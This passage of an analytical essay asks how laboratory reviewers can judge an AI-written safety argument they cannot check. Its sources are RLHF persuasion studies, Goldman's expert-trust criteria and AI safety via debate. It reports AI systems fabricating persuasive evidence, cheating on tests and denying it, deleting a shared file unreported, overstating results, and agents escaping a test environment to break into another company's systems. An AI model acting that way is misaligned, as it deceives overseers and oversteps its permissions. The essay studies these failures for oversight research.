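| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. If half of those answers were right, evaluators must have approved the wrong ones 17 percentage points more often than the right ones, so their approval had become weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

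The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Before training, a faulty program usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, some faulty programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although the model had never seen those tests. Its code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. In the question task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

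### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in this work's code when they tried to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. Training under these conditions can make a model more persuasive but not more accurate.

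Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but restored the passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the specialized reward model, which had produced the most striking result in the table.

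The coding result is more reliable. The software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Wen's team defended the setup as realistic in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, an online version of the critique. They said they hid the passage from the reward model because popular training software often cuts long texts short and a person with limited time can't check a long document.

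The hidden passage is the more realistic of the two features, because the reviewers of the ten-page safety argument also can't base their approval on facts they are unable to check. The shortened passages are a more serious problem because they left the model no way to find the right answer, whereas a laboratory's AI may well know whether the new model is safe. The experiment shows how far approval and correctness can diverge when training can reward only persuasion. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF creates that situation. The evaluators also had minutes rather than weeks, and with enough time they could have settled every question by reading the passage or running more tests.

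Consistent with the original result, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised a model's ratings and made it use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

### More claims and more errors

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), measured the political attitudes of 76,977 British adults in experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference between their final ratings and those of people who had no such conversation. An AI with web search also checked 466,769 claims the models had made. On a sample of messages, its accuracy scores agreed closely with those of two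 professional fact-checkers.

Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most effective training method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

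Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method, possibly because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. Another method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, produced no detectable gain in persuasion, but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points. This somewhat supports the idea that imitating good arguers is safer than searching for whatever persuades.

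The most persuasive instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction, and adapting arguments to personal information never added more than one point. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

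Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. Across all the conversations, the checker rated 81 percent of claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions overall, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of five to six, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent. A listener would therefore hear roughly seven false claims instead of one, but also about 15 true ones instead of five.

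### Whether the false claims did the persuading

False claims might have made the models more persuasive, or they might have been a side effect of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one large model to use made-up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than when told simply to use information. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

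A second large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and that people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

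So false claims were neither more nor less persuasive than true ones. An AI rewarded for persuasion therefore has little reason to check its facts, and making up a claim is often easier than finding a true one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model was rewarded for changing the beliefs of an AI juror and its invented claims rose from about one to more than six per trial.

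Listeners in these studies couldn't sense which claims were false, but many false claims are easy to identify by looking them up. If 30 percent of the factual claims in the ten pages were false, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them 97 percent of the time. Sampling works only for claims that somebody can check, and a document whose small facts are all correct may still reach the wrong conclusion. The political studies can't show how often that happens, because there is no agreed correct position on taxes or immigration.

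### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

A judge needs to know how often an arguer succeeds when it is right and how often when it is wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues measured both in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). They gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

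A follow-up compared DeepSeek v3 with the earlier human persuaders on the two kinds of question both studies used, trivia and misleading "illusion" questions. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often people chose the answer the persuader argued for. The last two show the likelihood ratio and the resulting confidence of a judge who starts at 20 percent.

| Persuader | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief after being convinced |
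|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 33% |
| Paid humans, same quiz | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 | 38% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 2.6 | 40% |
| Paid humans, questions shared with DeepSeek | 89.8% | 28.2% | 3.2 | 44% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, by 3.5 points when it argued for right answers and by 10.3 points when it argued for wrong ones. Part of this difference arises because people already followed human persuaders to right answers 85 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Even so, being convinced by Claude was weaker evidence that an answer was right than being convinced by a person. DeepSeek had a clear advantage over people only when arguing for wrong answers. All four ratios are far below the 36 that a judge would need to go from 20 to 90 percent confidence.

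Quiz takers scored 12.2 points higher than people who worked alone when Claude argued for the right answer, and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. Someone who heard both kinds of argument equally often would have done slightly better without Claude. Human persuaders raised and lowered scores by the same amount, 7.8 points.

Over the ten questions, the quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude towards wrong answers, but not clearly less likely to follow it towards right ones. After someone had stayed at least 80 percent sure of a correct answer that Claude argued against, the overall rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. A similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

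That defense depends on questions where the judge already knows the answer. Quiz takers met such questions within minutes, but reviewers of a safety argument may find only a few, and an AI could be honest about only those. The experiment also used short chats with members of the public about largely unrelated questions, so we can't assume the ratios in the table hold for experts who spend weeks on ten technical pages. The experiment does show that a persuader can become more effective while agreement with it becomes less informative.

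### What happened to the elite debaters

The 2026 study tested the AI against 56 competitive debaters, who might offer a better comparison than paid amateurs. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The AI still changed the opinions of the people it chatted with by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

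For a second round, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead was still 4.1 points. But when the researchers made another group of AI persuaders write at human length and speed, the estimated lead was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The AI normally answered within a second, in an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. People then rated its arguments almost 12 points weaker and said they had learned almost 12 points less from it. Their enjoyment of the conversation and their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

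When the AI had to write as little and as slowly as a debater, it was about as persuasive as one, which fits McKenna's view that the danger from AI arguments comes mainly from their quantity. Liu and colleagues had instead suggested that Claude persuaded people with words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". In the later study, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did and was still more persuasive.

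When reviewers read a document at their own pace, the AI loses its advantage in speed but not in volume. The experiment limited both at once, so it can't show which mattered more. A ten-page document may contain far more claims than any of these conversations, and each claim takes time to check. But the 2025 study found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message, so reviewers would avoid one source of influence if they only read the document and didn't question the same AI about it.

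The study measured the attitudes of ordinary people who chatted for about 15 minutes and were not told whether their partner was an AI. Reviewers know they are reading an AI's work, which may make them more careful. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, a small study of 51 debates, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) found that people were more critical when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

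Expertise may also help. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and even the better-informed people were survey participants rather than specialists.

Most of the persuasion also wore off within five to ten months. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nothing in the study indicates that people lose false beliefs faster than true ones, so it doesn't support having reviewers wait before they vote.

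### A discount or a breakdown

Most of these results suggest giving persuasive arguments less weight, but still some. In the quiz, agreement with Claude was still evidence for an answer, but weaker evidence than agreement with a paid human. Choosing the most persuasive of a dozen replies made political claims slightly less accurate, but most of them were still true. Pressure to persuade doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports that debate strategies selected for persuasion usually carried over to new questions better than strategies selected for truth.

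In the question task of Wen and colleagues, people ended up wrong more often than chance, which is the nearest result to a breakdown. During training, neither the model nor the reward model could usually tell which answer was right. The result is therefore a poor guide to RLHF in general, but a fair warning about training on questions where approval is no longer connected to whether an answer is true.

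The mild results have different limits. In the political experiments, the reward model chose from 12 or 20 replies at a time, and searches that small can easily miss a judge's rare, large errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 are also much weaker than the models a laboratory would now ask for a safety argument.

A laboratory could run a closer test by planting a known fault in one model, leaving another without it, and having its AI argue that each is free of the fault. Separate groups of reviewers would then read the most convincing draft of each argument, chosen from one, ten, a hundred or a thousand. If reviewers accepted the false argument more often as the number of drafts grew, but accepted the true one at about the same rate, the laboratory would know how much less to trust an argument chosen from more drafts. If they began to accept the false argument more often than the true one,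 their acceptance would no longer be evidence that an argument is true, at least for this kind of fault.

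## Judging the arguer when the argument is out of reach

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Reviewers who can't follow an AI's argument face the same question about the AI. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Laypeople may gain knowledge by trusting the right expert, but they don't have the expert's reasons for the conclusion.

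Another philosopher, Goldman (2001), replied in *Experts* that laypeople can have reasons for trusting an expert. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the cars going past, it is reasonable to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You then have reason to stop believing the speaker, even though you have learned nothing new about the passing cars.

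Goldman calls a statement esoteric for listeners who can't find out whether it is true, and exoteric for those who can. Listeners who can confirm an argument's premises, and see that they support the conclusion, have direct justification for believing it. When the premises are esoteric, listeners may still have indirect justification. They infer from how an expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject, and from this that the conclusion is probably true. Goldman lists five sources of evidence about experts:

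1. the arguments they give, and how they deal with objections
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of their expertise by others, including credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman was thinking of a novice who must choose between two people. All five sources change when the expert is an AI.

### How well it argues

Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, a listener has some reason to believe the first knows more. Speed and smoothness are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, considers experts whose interests differ from those of the people they advise, and doubts that even rebuttals are good evidence of knowledge. A good coach teaches a witness to respond confidently to every objection, including those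 the witness can't answer, and a listener who doesn't know the subject won't notice.

Training on human approval is coaching of this kind, since it can reward a fluent reply whether or not the model knows the subject. A model may also know a lot without being right about the question at hand. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether a model is scheming, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers think of it. A model that has read the whole literature can answer the secondary questions very well, and will then sound much like someone who is right about the primary ones.

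Reviewers learn more from a poor performance than from a good one. Suppose an AI fails to answer an objection 2 percent of the time when its argument is sound, and 10 percent of the time when the objection points to a real flaw. A failure then multiplies the odds of a flaw by five, while a good answer lowers them by only about 8 percent.

### How many agree

The laboratory could ask other AI systems to review the ten pages and count how many find them sound. Goldman warns against counting without asking how the reviewers came to agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. For two experts, X and Y, who both accept a claim,

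ratio for both = ratio for X × P(Y agrees with X if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X if it is false).

Suppose reviewers think a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, then learn that an AI system finds the argument for it sound. If the system's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 6, their belief rises to 60 percent. Acceptance by a second, fully independent system with the same ratio would raise it to 90 percent. But if the second system is equally likely to agree with the first whether or not the claim is true, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and belief stays at 60 percent. This holds even if the second system agrees only 40 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims. If it instead agrees 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 60 percent when it is false, its agreement would raise belief to 69 percent.

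Y adds something when it could have caught X's mistake, either by using separate evidence or by considering objections that X missed. Two copies of one model can do this to some extent, since different runs may turn up different things, but they have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and will tend to miss the same flaws. Models from different companies have different weights but learn from much of the same text.

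The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people can treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because experts in one field have often learned from the same third person. With AI systems, reviewers know from the start that the systems share a common source, so they can't use Pollock's default.

Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Coady defends, with qualifications, giving weight to how many experts hold a view. Numbers might matter even among followers because people choose whom to follow, so a large following can be evidence that the leader is reliable. This reason wouldn't apply to copies of a model, because a copy hasn't chosen to agree with the original.

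When reviewers give scores instead of a yes or a no, the cost of dependence is easy to calculate. Suppose the errors of n reviewers all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

which is the same as for n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. The table shows this effective number.

| Correlation between errors | 10 reviewers count as | 1,000 reviewers count as |
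|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.5, a group of any size provides no more evidence than two independent reviewers would. Finding a few reviewers who make different errors would help far more than adding copies of the same one. A laboratory could estimate the correlation by giving its AI reviewers arguments with planted errors and recording how often they miss the same ones.

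### Evidence that fails together

The same problem affects the evidence inside the ten pages. Bowkis and colleagues find it in what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even though they can't explain exactly how they do it. Deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another is hard to supervise, and so is combining many uncertain findings into one probability, as the AI did with its several hundred experiments.

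Combining findings correctly requires knowing which could be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the common weights and training of the AI agents, the common biases of the human reviewers, and the common assumptions and methods of the research itself. They expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research, though they argue for this without measuring it. AI can also produce much more research, so reviewers have more possible connections to consider and less time for each.

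Some of these connections are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique. But findings can also be connected as a group when no two of them are. Suppose three papers each have a 50 percent chance of being misleading, and any two of them are both misleading 25 percent of the time, as chance would predict. If the third is misleading whenever the other two are, all three will be misleading 25 percent of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent. Reviewers who compared the papers two at a time would miss this connection.

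The connections can also change suddenly. Many findings might depend on the assumption that a model can't influence its own training. If a new model learned to influence it, all those findings would fail at once, including ones that had been reliable for every earlier model.

One response is to have an AI select a few key papers for reviewers to examine closely. The reviewers then have fewer connections to understand, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they must trust the AI's choice of papers. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, which show how each piece of evidence depends on the others. These diagrams would let people see and dispute the assumed connections, but they can't include a connection that nobody has thought of.

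### Who can vouch for it

People usually rely on credentials because they can't examine an expert themselves. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify students who have learned the methods and facts the examiners accept. A credential is therefore only as good as the body that grants it. Guerrero describes industries that have set up institutions and supposedly peer-reviewed journals to give experts who favor them the right credentials.

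Genuine credentials don't settle a dispute when both sides have them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the "merchants of doubt", people who spread false doubts about established science. A layperson who consults someone who rates experts still has to decide which rater to trust.

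It isn't clear who could examine an AI that knows more than its reviewers. Human experts can certify it on questions they can answer, but the reviewers need to know how reliable it is on the questions those experts can't. A more capable AI could examine it on harder questions, but someone would have to vouch for that AI first.

Goldman thinks trust can spread from a few experts whose success people have seen for themselves to the students they train and the colleagues they recommend. The plan to have each generation of AI assess the next relies on a similar chain of trust. If each assessment had a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors were independent, ten in a row would all be right only about 60 percent of the time. A medical school can check its training by watching what happens to its graduates' patients, but an AI laboratory can't safely wait for the harm that would expose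 a bad assessment.

Outside testers avoid part of this difficulty by judging how an AI behaves. A tester can often see that an AI deleted a file it wasn't allowed to delete, even if the tester couldn't have done the AI's work.

### What its training rewarded

A financial interest can distort even a sincere expert's conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits but in 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could arise because companies fund studies of their more promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify checking who funded a study.

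An AI has no salary that could bias it, so reviewers should ask what its training rewarded. If people rated its arguments, it has learned to win their approval. If training rewarded it for finishing tasks, it may have learned to make tasks look finished. Guerrero notes that disclosing an interest helps little when everyone already knows about it and all the available experts share it. Reviewers face this problem when they compare several AI systems that were all trained on human approval.

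People who cannot check an AI's argument can learn more by observing whether the system cheats. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests that reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

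InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers tests of how often AI models cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The two Google models differ so much that a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. The report also describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

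The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the inference to higher-stakes settings. That is reasonable for a model that cheats in half its runs. A low cheating rate is weaker evidence that a model will be honest when it matters, because a model that cheated only when it expected to get away with it would do well on any test it recognized as one. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents models from memorizing the items, but models can still notice that a situation looks like a test.

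Asking the AI about its conduct adds little. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that AISI had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. When a user challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong, according to the news site CyberScoop. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and AISI's researchers suspected that the differences in cheating rates came from how developers had trained the models. If so, reviewers need cheating rates for the particular model that wrote the ten pages, and shouldn't assume that a more capable model is more honest.

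Guerrero's other remedy is to give experts a stake in being right, as when a lawyer gets paid only if the client wins. His best example is a story about China Southern Airlines, where the officials who had overseen the work to protect its computers from the year 2000 date change had to be in the air when it happened. But this only works if everyone can see afterwards whether the expert succeeded. The airline would have known by morning, while a laboratory might not find out for years that its AI was wrong about the new model.

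### What it got right before

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best of the five sources of evidence. A statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, even if the others can't say what it is. The evidence is especially strong when guessing would almost never succeed, as in choosing the right drug from tens of thousands.

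AI systems have impressive records of this kind in mathematics and programming. Levy uses car repair to show that such a record may be poor evidence about other work. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic is good at replacing brake pads, but that doesn't mean the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, an AI that has fixed a thousand visible faults has shown that it can fix faults, but its record is much weaker evidence for the claim in the ten pages that the new model has no serious fault left.

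There is some evidence that AI performance drops on work that is hard to score. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that on such tasks agents made critical errors, justified doing easier versions of the task and overstated what they had accomplished. Apparent successes on easily scored tasks also need checking, because at least 16 percent of those on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more involved cheating.

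Reviewers also need to know how often an AI guesses when it doesn't know the answer, especially in hard subjects. Suppose one model guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the questions it can't answer and declines the rest, while another guesses wrongly on only 5 percent. If each knows the answers to half the questions in a field, 63 percent of the first model's answers are right, compared with 95 percent of the second's. If each knows only one answer in ten, those figures fall to 16 and 69 percent. An AI that guesses can therefore have a good record on familiar questions but be unreliable on unfamiliar ones, while sounding equally sure on both.

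Even a high average accuracy can be too low for a long argument, because each step adds another chance of error. If each of 20 necessary steps is 97 percent likely to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 54 percent.

Reviewers can catch some of these errors without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the AI is consistent. They can ask it about a crucial step in several equivalent ways, each time in a new conversation. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, the AI may be making the same mistake every time.

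Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to build a track record on questions closer to the ones that matter. Researchers can have a non-specialist judge tasks that only a specialist finds easy to judge, and use the specialist's verdict as the ground truth. They can also give an AI research problems that people solved after its training data ends. Both methods use questions that are esoteric for the judge but have known answers. The reviewers would still have to assume that an AI reliable on these questions is also reliable on ones that no specialist can answer, but they would be extrapolating less than if they relied on its record at coding.

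Guerrero would judge experts by their record of integrity as well as their record of success, because a competent expert may still mislead people. Warning signs include quoting selectively, hiding unfavorable results, repeating claims after others have refuted them and claiming expertise in the wrong field. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an early record of this sort, lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both exceeding the task and some form of deception. Reviewers can use the list to decide what kinds of misconduct to test for, but they can't calculate a rate from it, because nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many deceptions went unnoticed.

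### Looking inside the arguer

Researchers can inspect an AI in a way that Goldman's novice could never inspect a human expert. Developers can record all the numbers that make up a model's internal activity. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate this activity into readable text, and has found internal thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. The company presents such methods as a way to detect dishonest reasoning. If the AI's internal activity showed that it regarded a step in the ten pages as false, the reviewers would have strong evidence against that step even if they couldn't understand it.

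The value of a clean result is harder to judge and depends on the share of deceptions the tool catches. Suppose the reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is deceiving them. If the tool catches 80 percent of deceptions and clears 95 percent of honest arguments, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If it catches only 20 percent of deceptions, the chance falls to about 9 percent. The laboratory can measure the catch rate on models it has trained to deceive in known ways, but those deceptions may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident.

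People may also find a readable translation convincing without being able to check it. If a laboratory trained the translator on how plausible readers found its results, it would repeat the mistake that made the arguments unreliable. It would also repeat that mistake if it kept retraining the arguer until the tool no longer found any problems, because a clean result would then be a training target.

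Guerrero separates an expert's sincerity from the accuracy of their claims. Inspection mainly provides evidence about sincerity, so even a perfect detector of deceit would miss an honest mistake. Inspection could still help by revealing doubts missing from the text, or by showing that the AI wrote down its conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards.

### Whether reviewers should stop choosing

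Levy argues that novices should give up trying to pick the right expert by Goldman's criteria, because applying them well requires the expertise that novices lack. For example, to decide whether a scientific consensus counts as independent agreement, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. Some reliance is necessary, since a biologist can't personally confirm the theory of evolution before using it, but the right amount differs from field to field. Philosophers already distrust experts who pass judgment outside their own subject, a practice they call epistemic trespassing. Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts is at least as unreliable.

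Levy accepts that people use the criteria, often successfully, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, while a person who distrusts the universities may check credentials just as carefully and end up trusting a crank. Neither can use the criteria to find out whether their initial trust or distrust was justified.

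Goldman's best answer is to look at the arguer's track record, since anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happened or a repaired car runs. Levy replies that where success is that easy to see, people have usually settled the dispute already. In the disputes that remain, the record is unclear or one side has worked to confuse it.

Guerrero had earlier proposed that a neutral body do what individual novices can't, by keeping a public database of experts with their credentials, past successes and any evidence about their integrity. Courts and journalists could then consult experts drawn from it at random, so that nobody could pick one who agreed with them. Levy also recommends institutions. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments and trade associations developed ways to vouch for the quality of goods, and he thinks people now need something similar for claims.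 The two disagree mainly about whether a person without such help can have good reasons to trust one expert over another.

Levy's objection is weaker for a laboratory than for a juror or a voter. A laboratory can choose its own test questions, run the same AI on them thousands of times, plant faults to see whether it reports them, and record what happens inside it. A novice could not organize such tests of a human expert, who would not agree to them anyway. The laboratory also employs experts, who can judge the parts of the work in their own fields.

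The objection still applies to the last step, where the reviewers must extend their trust from questions with known answers to a question without one. However many tests the AI has passed, they can't test whether they are right to do this. If the tests were bad, perhaps because an earlier AI designed them, careful reviewers would extend their trust just as confidently as if the tests were good. A laboratory can reduce this risk by having outsiders design some of the tests and by deciding, before anyone reads the AI's ten pages, which results would count against it.

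## Having a second AI argue the other side

Reviewers who can neither check an argument nor be sure of its author can ask a second AI to attack it. Ideally the second AI knows as much as the first, so the laboratory no longer has to find a human critic who is as well informed as the author. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game:

1. Two AIs see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same.
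2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One wins and the other loses.

They proposed the game mainly as a way to train AI systems, but a judge can also use it to test a single argument. The game rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend whichever part of a false story the opponent attacks, while the opponent needs to expose only one part.

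Suppose a traveler asks where to go on vacation and judges a debate between two AIs. The first AI says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong. So the debate should end when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure.

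### Settling a large dispute with one small check

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a judge can settle a dispute that is too large to check. Suppose an AI says there are 169 primes below 1,000. There are 168, but the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. The AI must say how many primes are below 500 and how many are above. If it says 95 and 74, the judge can confirm that these add up to 169, and the opponent points to the upper half, which contains only 73. The AI then has to divide its 74 between two smaller ranges, and the opponent again points to the one with the wrong count. After about ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A dispute about the primes below a trillion would take only about 40 halvings.

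The possible objections and replies to an argument form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. If both sides make their best move at every turn, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate professional Go moves can still learn which of two players is probably better by watching them play one game and counting the score.

This has a precise counterpart in the theory of computation. Let H be a quick check that a judge can carry out. A judge who checks a proposed solution x to a question q can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes

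there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think this class is probably much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because real debaters don't play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

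"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When two AIs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The AIs could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like.

### Whether people know the rules of argument

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Ngo's post about debate, objected to the comparison with Go. The rules of Go are simple and everyone agrees on the score, so players need help only with searching the enormous number of possible games. Using debate for moral questions assumes that people know the rules of good argument equally well. If human judgment has weaknesses, a strong search for winning arguments will find them. Steiner added that researchers could try to correct those weaknesses, but then the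 corrections, not debate, would be aligning the AI, and debate would only be a sophisticated search for whatever people approve of. Argument may also be less fair than Go, where no player can place a stone that makes it impossible for the other to win.

Another commenter suggested using debate only for mathematics and physics, for example to find a provably secure alignment method. Steiner replied that this would first require defining "alignment", which is a moral question, and that even a more objective debate would depend on people, who are bad at judging arguments. Ngo was more hopeful because avoiding disaster only requires arguments good enough to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than finding the truth about every subtle question.

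Irving and colleagues had raised some of these worries themselves. Judges may accept a false statement because they already believe it, or may have to rule on an inference full of words they don't understand. Someone who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" can still see that if there is only one, and each has only one "left adjoint", then that left adjoint is unique. But Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on such judgments, and thought only experiments could show whether people are good enough at them.

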